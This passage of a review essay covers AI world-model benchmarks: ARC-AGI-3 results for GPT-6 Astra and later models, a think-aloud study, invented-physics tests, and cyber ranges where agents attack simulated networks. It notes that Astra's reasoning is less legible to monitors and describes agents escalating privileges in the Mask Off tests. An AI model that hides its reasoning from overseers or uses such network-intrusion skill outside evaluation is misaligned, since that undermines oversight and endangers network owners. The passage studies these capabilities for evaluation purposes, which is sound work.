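OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, five weeks after publishing its memory experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 then held the record on the semi-private games with a score of 30.2%, which ARC Prize had verified in July. Astra scored 62.7% on those games in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With the Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

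### How much the setup contributed

ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. These are the scores on the semi-private games, with the cost of each run to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
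| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the Adapter, effort made almost no difference. The best and worst scores are 3.2 points apart, which is less than the value of two games at 1.8 points each. ARC Prize lists the top score as 99.95%, so Astra lost about 3% of the marks for one of the 55 games.

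In the Standard harness, effort mattered much more, but more effort didn't always raise the score. Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but only 17.5% at low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. With reasoning switched off, Astra may have done its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness carries forward. At low effort, it may have done that thinking privately, and the harness then discarded it.

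The bottom row also complicates the explanation that models do badly because they lose their private reasoning. If "none" means no private reasoning, the Adapter had almost nothing to retain, yet the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain must then have come from something else the Adapter does, probably keeping more of the game's history, in full or as a summary.

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Constantin rightly objects that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different setups. But the headline overstates the harness's role. The Hacker News commenter intenex quotes an estimate from OpenAI that Sol would score about 30% with the settings that Astra used.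 If that is accurate, switching from Sol to Astra with the same settings added about 70 points. The Adapter can help a model keep what it has worked out, but the model still has to work out each game's rules because the Adapter doesn't contain them.

### Fewer actions than people

At max effort with the Adapter, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. The baseline is the median for players who completed the level, so on nearly every level Astra used fewer actions than at least half of them.

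The official score can't register a lead this large, because the score for a level stops at 1.15.

ARC Prize had expected AI systems to win games but still need many more actions than people. This didn't happen, which makes sense for small games with fixed rules, because a player who knows the rules can plan a whole level before acting. Most wasted actions therefore come from not knowing the rules yet, and Astra's low action counts suggest that it found them quickly.

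Astra cost much more per game than a human tester. ARC Prize puts the cost of a human tester at $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, assuming it played each of the 55 games once.

### The models that followed

By early December, at least three more models had come close to a perfect score or reached one. Faisal reports results in both setups from ARC Prize's announcement of December 4:

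| Model | Date listed (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 81.2% | 97.7% (setup not labeled) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's scores are from the semi-private games, and the other scores presumably are too. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's list, which doesn't label setups, but it is almost certainly not a Standard score. Fable leads Astra by about 11 points in the Standard harness.

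The models' ranking therefore depends on the setup. Fable gained only about 17 points outside the Standard harness, while Gemini 4 Argon gained 48. Fable may simply keep better notes. Earlier Claude models also wrote more of their thinking in their visible replies than GPT and Gemini models did.

ARC Prize's list has two more models above 96%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.37%, again without the setup. But many models released that fall still did very badly. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did only slightly better on the puzzles, at 83.9%, but scored 72.44% on the games. Different setups could account for part of the 70-point gap on ARC-AGI-3, but the gap is further evidence that working out a rule from given examples and discovering one by acting are separate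 skills.

### Reading Astra's notes

None of these scores reveals what a model had understood about a game. Astra's notes provide better evidence. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote them in a compact shorthand that it made up as it played, more precise than the notes of earlier models. (Claude Opus 5 had already turned games into algebra in July, as The Decoder reported.)

Three of the published notes come from s5i5, a public game. From the notes, the game appears to have colored parts that lengthen and shorten, a rotating hub, and buttons that control them. The parts have no names, so Astra refers to them by their color numbers.

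| Astra's note | Meaning | Part of the world model |
|---|---|---|
| `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` | This is level 8. The hub is in rotation position 2, with part 8 apparently pointing down, and part 14 has length 1. | State |
| `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | A click at (39,4) shortens part 9, one at (49,18) rotates the hub, and one at (59,11) lengthens part 14. | Mechanisms |
| `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | Lengthen part 8 to 3, pull part 10 back to 2, then shorten part 8 to 1. | Plan |

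The second note translates directly into mechanisms of the kind used for the corridor. If each click adds one unit, which the note doesn't specify, its last entry becomes:

if the action is a click at (59,11), then length′(14) = length(14) + 1

The plan lengthens part 8 and then shortens it two steps later, presumably because part 8 has to be long while part 10 moves. A system that had only learned which clicks tend to bring progress would be unlikely to plan a change and then undo it.

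The note from wa30, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", shows a different strength, in that it records what the player is carrying and which way it faces as well as where it stands. In a game about carrying things, the effect of a key press probably depends on all three. The rules would seem to change at random to a player who tracked only position.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the harness that stores a game's history in a log, and let it run its own code. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote `maze_solver.py` to find routes, then put the combat rules in `combat_solver.py` and a model of the patrols in `patrol_solver.py`. A fourth program, `sync_state.py`, compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Astra had built an executable world model much like the ones Rodionov and others had told their agents to build.

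All this is stronger evidence of a world model than a high score, which a program can get by replaying human moves. Astra's notes contain specific, testable claims. If a click at (59,11) didn't lengthen part 14, the next frame would show that, and anyone with the game's source code can also check the claim.

The notes probably also affected how Astra played, which was much less clear for the reasoning traces from the spring. ARC Prize says Astra chose which notes to carry forward, as models do in the Standard harness, where they depend on their notes to remember which button does what.

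A direct test would swap the coordinates of two buttons in a note and check whether Astra then clicked the wrong one. This would be the written equivalent of the interventions on Othello networks, but ARC Prize doesn't report trying it. ARC Prize also chose examples that stood out and doesn't say how often Astra's notes were wrong. A correct note about a button helps with one goal in one game, but it doesn't show whether Astra could predict a hidden part of the board or notice a rule change, both of which WorldTest tests.

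### What people said while they played

The October think-aloud study by Liu and colleagues provides counts, which ARC Prize's examples lack. Its 64 participants, recruited online, first had to beat a practice game within ten minutes while thinking aloud. They were then given three of the 25 public games, with up to an hour for each. The researchers told them that detailed commentary mattered more than speed, and an on-screen message reminded them to keep talking after about ten seconds of silence. The study kept only the 144 games that participants won.

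They compared these with 250 published recordings of AI models, one of each of the 25 games for each of ten configurations. Four configurations used a minimal harness: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol at two levels of effort, and Astra in the Standard harness. The other six were two versions of VISTA, two of Schema, one of OPINE-World, and Astra with the Provider Adapter.

To find out when players learned each rule, the researchers added code to the games that logged when each mechanism first took effect, which they call its *trigger*. GPT-5.6 Sol then read the recordings and marked the first point at which the player had clearly recognized the mechanism. The researchers checked 100 of these judgments by hand and agreed with 97.

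People and models sometimes recognized a mechanism before it had been triggered. This happened for 4.0% of the mechanisms that people recognized and between 5.6% and 13.2% of those that models recognized, depending on the configuration. For example, one person playing tu93 identified the green square at the end of the maze as the goal before action 14, but only reached it at action 23. Some of these early recognitions were ordinary guesses from experience, since a distinctive square at the end of a maze is an obvious candidate for a goal.

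For most rules, recognition came after the trigger. Recognition took people an average of 90.8 actions, compared with 24.4 for models with the more elaborate harnesses. People are probably faster than this suggests, because they had no reason to save actions and may have understood a rule long before they said anything that revealed it.

People and models also described rules differently. Liu and colleagues call a description *qualitative* if it gives the general idea of a mechanism but leaves out details such as timing or distance. They found at least one qualitative description in 50.0% of the games people won and in 14.3% of the 119 games won by agents using VISTA, Schema or OPINE-World.

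In tu93, for example, one person said that an enemy follows the player's path and planned to lead it on a detour, but didn't work out how far behind it stays. Claude Opus 4.8, playing the same game in OPINE-World, wrote down a patrolling enemy's rows as 16, 22, 28, 34 and 40, with a round trip of eight moves. From that one can calculate where the enemy will be at any time. If it is in row 16 now, then after 21 moves it will have made two round trips and five more moves, and will be in row 34 on the way back.

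The harnesses probably explain much of this difference. Schema and OPINE-World have the agent write a program that simulates the game, which requires a more exact rule than "follows the player somehow". Astra isn't among the 119 games, but its shorthand is clearly precise.

The study also tracked mistakes and whether players corrected them:

| In games that the player won | People (144 games) | AI agents (119 games) |
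|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusions about a rule | 15, of which 11 corrected (73%) | 593, of which 451 corrected (76%) |
| Failed attempts at a goal or sub-goal | 1,002, with 916 recoveries (91%) | 822, with 728 recoveries (89%) |
| Pressed or clicked the wrong thing | 136, of which 134 corrected | 7, of which 6 corrected |
| Admitted not understanding a rule, with no explanation to offer | 79 times | 29 times |

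The correction rates in the first row are similar, but the comparison is very rough because people had only 15 recorded wrong conclusions. Models write their conclusions into notes and code, where a researcher can check them, while people leave most of theirs unsaid. This surely explains some of the 40-fold gap in recorded mistakes about the rules. The last row may reflect a real difference, with people more willing to stay puzzled and models quicker to settle on an explanation. It could also be another effect of how the two groups express themselves.

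People and models both spent about half of their information-seeking actions testing a specific hypothesis. People spent another 40.6% trying things in an unfamiliar situation, compared with 10.7% for the models. However, the researchers put 35.5% of the models' information-seeking actions in a mixed category that they hardly ever used for people, so the true difference could be much smaller.

### Better play, fewer visible signs of understanding

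The same study includes recordings of Astra at max effort on the public games in both setups, which allow a closer look at what the Adapter changed.

| Astra on the public games | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Games completed | 12 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Levels completed | 137 of 183 | 183 of 183 |
| Main mechanisms visibly recognized | 77.5% | 41.2% |
| Recognized mechanisms later abandoned | 55 of 221 (25%) | 4 of 132 (3%) |

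The last row supports the view that poor memory was holding models back. In the Standard harness, Astra worked out a rule correctly and later lost it in a quarter of cases. Liu and colleagues warn that the recordings differ in how much they reveal, so an abandoned rule is easier to spot in some of them. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because agents using Schema and OPINE-World also wrote down a great deal and abandoned only about 4% of the rules they had recognized.

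In the row above it, Astra won every game in the setup where it showed the least understanding. The likely reason is that the Adapter preserves Astra's reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read, so Astra has less need for visible notes. This limits what anyone can learn from the best results, since the 99.9% score and the detailed notes probably come from different setups.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, partly because Astra can solve problems in fewer written steps. Future AI systems may therefore build better internal models of their environments while leaving researchers less evidence of those models.

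With the Adapter, Astra completed every game but triggered only 287 of the 320 mechanisms that Liu and colleagues list as necessary for doing so. Either some of those mechanisms are avoidable or the detection code missed some that Astra triggered. People triggered 98.4% of the mechanisms they had the chance to trigger. Astra's more direct play saves actions but may teach it less about the game, which would matter if someone then gave it a different goal in the same game.

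### Practice on similar games

The companies could have trained their models on games like these. By September the public games had been available for more than five months, and a developer could easily have commissioned or generated hundreds of similar ones.

In a footnote to its launch post, OpenAI says that Astra ran with two changed settings and that these changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". This statement is about the harness settings, the same two that OpenAI had tested in July, and does not cover Astra's training data.

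ARC Prize relies mainly on keeping games hidden. Chollet and colleagues explain that it reports record scores only on semi-private and private tasks, to reduce the risk that models have seen the tasks or that developers have tuned a system to them. This makes memorized solutions an unlikely explanation for the 99.9% score, although semi-private games pass through the companies' servers during testing. Models may still have practiced on similar games, and Chollet and colleagues had already concluded that this kind of practice was inflating scores on the earlier puzzles.

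The think-aloud data offer a weak check on whether models had memorized the public games. A model that had memorized the rules should often state a rule before seeing it in action. Astra did this for 9.3% of the mechanisms it recognized in the Standard harness, less often than Opus 5 (11.4%) or Sol at max effort (12.7%) in similar setups. Astra might have known rules without writing them down, but there is no sign that it knew the games better in advance than older models did.

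Practice with the genre is harder to detect and less damaging to the result. An AI that has played hundreds of grid games has probably learned that a shrinking bar counts steps and that matching shapes often opens something. These are abstract models in Ying and colleagues' sense, and they make the AI more likely to guess correctly how a new game works before its first move. It still has to find out what each button does in that game. Chollet's 2019 formula counts such practice as part of what the system starts with, so the same score would earn it less credit for intelligence.

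The competition provides an open example of this kind of practice. Frieder built a recorder into the system to save the agent's sessions for further training, though none of that training used the test games. If companies did the same on a larger scale, that would help explain how so many models passed 96% within three months, but so would a general improvement in reasoning. The published scores can't separate these two explanations. Tests in other kinds of environments can, because practice on grid games should help much less there.

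### Four readings of the result

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the most ambitious interpretation. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence, but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to test whether AI can efficiently build causal world models and achieve goals without instructions, and it concludes that "Astra clears this bar." It doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. One family of games can't establish that.

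The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, also accepts that Astra builds world models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, calls it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates them. But he considers the key question to be how robust this ability is, and says the answer is unknown. He expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks, and better results where answers can be checked.

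Marcus is right about robustness, but he is only partly vindicated. Astra's notes are symbolic and seem to help, which supports the view that explicit symbols are useful for modeling a new environment. They don't show that an AI system needs a separate symbolic component, because as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, a neural network wrote them. Marcus regrets how little OpenAI has disclosed about how Astra works.

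Astra more than doubled Opus 5's record even in the Standard harness, where Fable 5.2 has since reached 81.2%. This makes Constantin's view that the gains came from the harness the least convincing of the four.

Some anecdotal evidence supports Marcus's expectations. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users found faults in GPT-6.2 Astra within days of its perfect score. Complaints about a product used for many kinds of work are weak evidence about world models, though.

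### What the games leave out

ARC Prize lists several limits of its own test. The rules are deterministic, the mechanics and goals are closed-ended, and the scope and format are tightly bounded. Each of these limits makes it easier to build a world model.

When rules are deterministic, a single observation can disprove a wrong guess about them. The corridor player needed to see the door shut only once. If a click opened the door 70% of the time, the player would need about 21 clicks to estimate that rate with a standard error of 10 percentage points (√(0.7 × 0.3 / 21) = 0.1). A learner that is very efficient with fixed rules might still be bad at deciding how many observations are enough.

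A closed goal is a winning state that the game signals when the player reaches it. The player has to discover the goal but can be sure that one exists. The small scale matters because a game has about 14 mechanisms on average, few enough to list in full, whereas nobody could list every mechanism in a hospital or a city.

### Proposals for harder tests

Since both people and models guess some rules from experience, Liu and colleagues propose that future tests use environments where experience misleads. Mars, an existing test, does this by changing the terrain, how characters behave and the order in which tasks depend on one another. Designers could also program only simple local rules and let larger effects emerge from combinations of them, so that the player has to discover effects nobody wrote down as a rule.

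They also want rules that take longer to infer. Many mechanisms in ARC-AGI-3 cause an immediate, visible change near the player, which is partly why models recognize them within a couple of dozen actions. Hidden states, chance and delayed effects would force a player to combine evidence from many actions. An environment could also be too large to model cell by cell, which would favor rough descriptions like "it follows me", and models that rely on exact simulators might struggle.

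Their last proposal is to require longer plans. A player might have to build a machine that sorts and transports objects, and work out which components it needs. Even a player who knew how each component behaved would have to test the assembled machine, because the components could interact in unexpected ways. Liu and colleagues support this by reporting that people took another 95.1 actions on average to finish a level after recognizing all the main rules, and agents with harnesses took 49.2. Those averages cover only levels where the recordings show that the player had recognized all those rules, which was true of 228 of the 1,057 levels people completed and one of the 183 that Astra completed with the Adapter. The case for longer plans doesn't depend much on these averages, because Astra's near-perfect score shows that the current levels are too easy for it.

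Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and aim it at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. In September, ARC Prize also said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. If ARC-AGI-4 concentrates on invention, it may not test how models handle chance, hidden states or changing rules, and researchers will need other environments for that.

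## 2025 and 2026: unfamiliar settings outside the grid games

In tests of invented physics, a model gets a simulated world whose laws differ from the real ones and tries to work them out by choosing experiments. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, these tests include measurement noise and chance. GPT-6 Astra came first in three such tests in the fall of 2026, but its scores ranged from 16.7% to 98.6%. Much of that range comes from how much the researchers told the model and how strictly they scored its answers.

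### Changing a known law

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes the operators and exponents in 12 familiar laws, such as those of gravitation and radioactive decay, to make 108 new ones. Each new law appears once on its own and twice inside a larger system, for a total of 324 tasks. The laws are new to the model, but the goal and the variables are familiar.

Suppose gravity in the invented world follows F = G m₁m₂ / r^1.5, with an exponent of 1.5 where Newton's law has 2. A model can keep the masses fixed and double the distance. The force then falls by a factor of about 2.8, whereas Newton's law predicts 4. If the model makes the distance k times larger and the force drops from F₁ to F₂, the exponent is

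p = ln(F₁/F₂) / ln k

Noise makes the choice of experiment important. If each force reading has a random error of 5%, the estimate of p has a standard error of about 0.10 for k = 2 and 0.03 for k = 10.

GPT-5 scored 75.9% overall and 40.3% on the hardest combination of law and system. Even slight noise sharply reduced the models' accuracy. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results aren't evidence about current models.

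In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested Astra in October and measured how well a model can do with general knowledge alone. They used 20 classic laws and 24 relations from papers published after Astra's training data ends, and made an altered version of each. Astra first had to predict results without seeing any data. In separate runs, it could do unlimited experiments, with no noise in the results. The table shows how often all of Astra's predictions were within tolerance, and how often it also found the exact equation.

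| Laws | No data | Own experiments | Own experiments, exact equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 56.7% | 100% | 63.3% |
| Classic, altered | 0% | 95.0% | 1.7% |
| From 2026 papers | 23.6% | 100% | 19.4% |
| From 2026 papers, altered | 0% | 98.6% | 16.7% |

The zeros show that general knowledge alone wasn't enough for the altered laws, so Astra must have learned them from its experiments. It rarely found the exact equation, and Zhao and colleagues observe that strong models tend to fit polynomials instead of looking for a physical idea. An accurate approximation meets the narrow definition of a world model, but a polynomial can fit well within the range a model has explored and fail badly outside it. *SciGame* seems to test only within that range.

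The researchers also conclude that with eight or fewer observations, models do better with preset data than with experiments they choose themselves. On the altered 2026 relations, Astra scored 65.3% with preset data and 30.6% with its own experiments. This comparison is unfair because the runs with preset data had to end after eight observations, while a model choosing its own experiments had no limit and so no reason to finish by then.

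### Hidden variables and untried conditions

*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) made the task much harder. A program generated 80 systems from private seeds, in 20 domains such as ecology, chemical kinetics and waves. The model gets a short description, a list of measured signals and a budget for experiments. It isn't told how many hidden variables there are, and some signals may be pure noise. It writes its theory as a program in a supplied modeling language, and standard software estimates the coefficients.

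The hidden tests use conditions outside the ordinary range, interventions the model may not have been able to try, and much longer runs. For deterministic systems, a program passes if its average error is below a tenth of the system's own variation, even on the hardest group of tests.

Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems (60%) and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven models each solved between 17 and 24. A model can use general scientific knowledge to guess plausible terms, but it can't get the equations from that knowledge. In 12 of the domains, Ji and colleagues discarded any system whose equations matched one of 300 named laws. Such matches were rare anyway, occurring in about one in 20,000 generated systems in kinetics and mechanics.

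Astra solved 9 of the 16 systems with built-in randomness and 39 of the other 64, so chance wasn't its main obstacle. Hidden variables only partly explained the models' failures. When the researchers gave four models 18 of the systems again with every hidden variable recorded, the models succeeded in 17 of 72 attempts, up from 8. They still usually failed to find how the variables affect one another.

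In 268 of the 490 failed attempts, the correct program with its coefficients left blank would have passed after the software fitted them to the data the model had bought, so most failures did not come from a lack of data.

DeepSeek v4.1 Flash shows how a theory can get worse as it fits the data better. It was modeling two populations that depend on a supply of nutrients. At the lowest supply, its final program had the second population, b, change at the rate

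db/dt = −0.427b + 0.441b²

This population shrinks if b is below 0.97 and grows without limit if b is above it. None of the low-supply runs DeepSeek bought went above 0.97, so nothing in its data contradicted the formula. The error on the purchased data was 76% lower than with its first program, but the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. A low-supply run with a larger starting population might have exposed the mistake.

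Better software around a model can reduce such errors. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (November 2026), Yu, Feng and colleagues had small models keep a tree of hypotheses, check each one against all the evidence so far, and review the whole tree before answering. This raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy on NewtonBench from 37.7% to 53.0%. Sampling four hypotheses at a time and picking the best, without the tree, raised it only to 40.3%. With another small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of runs in which the model noticed conflicting evidence but kept its belief fell from 15.7% to 9.5%. These results support Rodionov's suggestion that agents should maintain several models of a game at once, though the experiments didn't involve games.

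### Exploring without a question

In all these tests, the model is told that there is a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) removes that hint. The model is in a simulated 3D room with balls and boxes, where it can push and throw objects and design its own devices to test them. The prompt starts with "Explore freely and report what you learn." In 14 of the 15 scenes, one law of physics is different. The scenes seem to involve no chance, but some laws depend on timers hidden from the model.

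In one scene, a red ball and a blue ball changed color when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. Two rules could explain this: either the balls swap colors, or each ball flips between red and blue. Astra tested them by making two red balls collide, which should leave both red if balls swap colors and turn both blue if they flip. Both stayed red, which fits the swapping rule. The test was the same kind of informative action as the step to the right in the corridor.

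Astra identified a law and supported it with evidence in 16.7% of runs, or 7 of 42 if each scene had three runs. The other 11 models never did. The gap is much smaller without the evidence requirement, as Astra identified the law correctly in 19.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 16.7%. None of Opus 5's reports passed the evidence check, which requires support for every claim. Opus 5 explored for more than twice as many turns as Astra, so its reports probably made more claims that needed support. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, is from the same company as Astra, which could also have affected the results.

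Astra's own low score may reflect stopping too early rather than an inability to find the laws. It usually stopped after about 40 of its 100 turns, and raising the limit to 500 didn't help. In one scene it showed that red balls attract each other, but failed because it hadn't established how the force depends on distance. Someone asked to explore freely might reasonably stop there. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem because the game continues until the player reaches the goal.

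Telling Astra that the laws might be altered and giving it a clue for each scene raised its success rate to 28.6%. That is only about five more successful runs, so the increase could be due to chance. Even with the clue, Astra failed in most runs, so not knowing what to look for can't fully explain its failures.

### Popular games and a sequel

The evidence from ordinary video games is much weaker. Ying and colleagues argued in 2025 for testing world models with novel games. In February 2026, *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues) used a language model, with human feedback, to rebuild 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam. It compared seven models with 106 people, who played each game for two minutes. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median.

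That number is a geometric mean with a minimum of 1 per game, so very low scores pull it down sharply. A model that matched the median person in half the games and scored the minimum in the other half would get √(100 × 1) = 10. The models made almost no progress in 30% to 40% of the games. They did worst in games that require memory, planning or learning how the world works.

These games are only partly novel. The prompt describes each game, so the model knows roughly what to do, and knowledge of similar games should help. The rebuilt version, with its own levels and details, is the new part. The roles of chance and hidden information presumably vary from game to game. The models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the result is not evidence about models from late 2026.

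The only demonstration with a newer model is a video, cited by OpenAI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beats a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card-battle game released after the model's training cutoff. Chance matters in this game, and *AgenticSTS* (2026) describes it as a test where recall is much less useful than calculating from the current state. But the game is a sequel, so Sol could have known the basic rules and strategy from the original. Its rules can also be written out as text, so a player has much less to discover than in ARC-AGI-3. One win, with no count of failed attempts, is weak evidence even of skill at this game.

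### Programming languages that few people use

In March 2026, Sharma and Chopra's *EsoLang-Bench* tested five models on the same 80 programming problems in common and obscure languages. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript, but models solved only 0% to 11% in five of the obscure languages, including Brainfuck, which has a tiny set of commands, and Befunge-98, whose programs run in two dimensions. The goal is familiar and nothing is random. The languages are unfamiliar but not strictly new, since a model may have read public descriptions of them in training.

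Tools change this task considerably. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes agents that could run and debug their code in the same languages. Metaprogramming means writing a program that writes other programs, so an agent can work mostly in a language it knows well and needs to understand the obscure one only well enough to generate code in it. The low scores from March therefore don't show what an agent with these tools could do, and they predate the strongest current models.

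### Do these tests agree with ARC-AGI-3?

Two more physics tests help with this comparison because they included several of the models tested on ARC-AGI-3. In *DiscoverPhysics* (May 2026), Wiemann, Smith and colleagues had models study moving particles in 22 invented worlds, with noisy measurements and sometimes invisible particles. To pass, a model had to both predict the motion and explain it. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (September 2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues added hidden terms to 118 published formulas and let models query a noisy simulator. Their test, SciLaws-Bench, scores how much of the new formula's structure a model recovers.

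| Model | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private, official minimal setup | DiscoverPhysics, one attempt | SciGame, altered 2026 relations, own experiments | SciLaws-Bench, structure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | 26.4% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 21.7% | 68.1% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | not tested | not tested | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not tested | 73.6% | 48.1% |
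| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | not tested | 98.6% | 72.5% (listed as GPT-6) |

Astra ranks first among these models on all the tests, but the order below it varies. Sol scored 18 times as high as GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-3, but the two are close on SciGame's altered 2026 relations, and GPT-5.5 led by 85.0% to 63.3% on the altered classic laws. GPT-5.5 also led on SciLaws-Bench, where Huang and colleagues ran the models at medium effort. Part of the gap on ARC-AGI-3 probably came from the prompt, which ARC Prize changed between its tests of the two models.

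A model scores 50% on SciLaws-Bench if it always gives the published formula and misses every added term, so Sol's and Opus 4.8's scores of about 50% are weak evidence that they discovered anything new.

The DiscoverPhysics results are more informative about the spring failures. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, but they passed more than a fifth of the invented worlds in DiscoverPhysics on a single attempt. This counts against the claim that such models can't build a working model of an unfamiliar environment. DiscoverPhysics was easier in some ways, because the models knew what to look for, had a tool for fitting parameters, and needed only a few rounds of experiments instead of hundreds of moves.

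Claude's Fable models are harder to rank. Fable 5.2 beat Astra in ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, and Astra beat Fable 5.1 on Unsatz, but the two results involve different versions of Fable.

The physics tests suggest that at least part of Astra's progress was general, so practice with similar games probably doesn't fully explain its jump on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 25 points higher than Sol on SciGame's altered 2026 relations, where practice on grid games should help very little. OpenAI could also have trained it on invented physics, since NewtonBench had been public for almost a year. But Astra came out two months before Unsatz was published, so it is unlikely to have practiced on that test, and it still solved twice as many systems as any other model except Fable 5.1.

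## 2026: unfamiliar computer networks

In computer networks, the ability to model an unfamiliar environment has serious practical consequences. In a 2026 talk, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Uri Rolls, who runs the security company Arithmetic, compared an intruder in an unknown network to a player in an ARC-AGI-3 game. Neither has instructions, and an action in one place can change something in another. Wolf thought AI models struggled with both because they couldn't build a dynamic model of what was happening. If that's right, an AI model that does badly at the games should also do badly in unfamiliar networks.

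The terms used for the corridor fit a computer network fairly well. The state includes which machines are running, which accounts exist and what each account is allowed to do. The actions are commands and requests. One mechanism might be "if an account belongs to the finance group, it can open the finance folder". An intruder sees only the replies to its own requests, so it usually sees much less of the state than an ARC-AGI-3 player does.

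Networks are easier, though, because the intruder knows its goal from the start and most of the software is familiar even if the network isn't. In Ying and colleagues' terms, training supplies the abstract model (how login systems usually work), and the intruder has to build the instance model (who can log in to what on this network).

### Mask Off

Arithmetic built a benchmark called Mask Off to test this ability. It covers only access control, the rules about which users can do what. Many access control failures are logic mistakes that arise between systems. Similarly, a nightclub's door staff might check tickets while the bartender assumes they also check ages. Each is acting reasonably, but a 15-year-old with a ticket can buy a drink. You can't find the mistake by looking only at the door or only at the bar.

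Arithmetic's researchers look for unreported flaws of this kind in widely used open-source software, then build live environments around them from several connected applications. The agent starts as a user with few privileges. It has basic tools but no internet access or source code, so it must learn from how the running systems respond. It can't have read about the flaw in training, because Arithmetic's researchers discovered it themselves.

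An automatic check at the end tests whether the agent did something its account wasn't allowed to do. Others along the way record how far it got. The intermediate checks matter because full solutions are long (one that Rolls described takes about 16 steps) and models rarely complete them.

Rolls and Wolf showed a snapshot of the results with only one solve under "K1", which probably means one attempt per task. Under "K5", presumably five attempts, a GPT model was the only public model to solve anything. In one environment, GPT-5.5 worked out how to get past the access rules. The other models found nearly all the information they needed but didn't realize what it allowed them to do. On a different task, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model jumped between unrelated probes, reached the decisive check, and didn't see how to get around it.

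This is similar to Opus 4.7's failure in cd82, where it knew how to rotate the container and how to pour the paint but never combined the two. The Mask Off evidence is better in one respect, because it comes from an automatic check rather than someone's interpretation of a reasoning trace. But the check shows only that the information reached the agent. An agent that sends hundreds of requests could overlook the one important reply, or lose it from its context window, and would then fail without having had the chance to draw the inference.

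Rolls and Wolf also didn't give the number of tasks or say how often human experts solve them. Arithmetic wants to train models on this kind of data, so it has an interest in showing that current models fall short. The talk is reasonable evidence that these tasks were very hard for models in the first half of 2026, but it can't establish that a poor world model was the cause.

### The ranges that models completed in spring

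The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has broader evidence. It runs *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment. AISI updated the results a month later in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

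| Reported (2026) | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not completed, average of 16 of 32 steps | Not completed |
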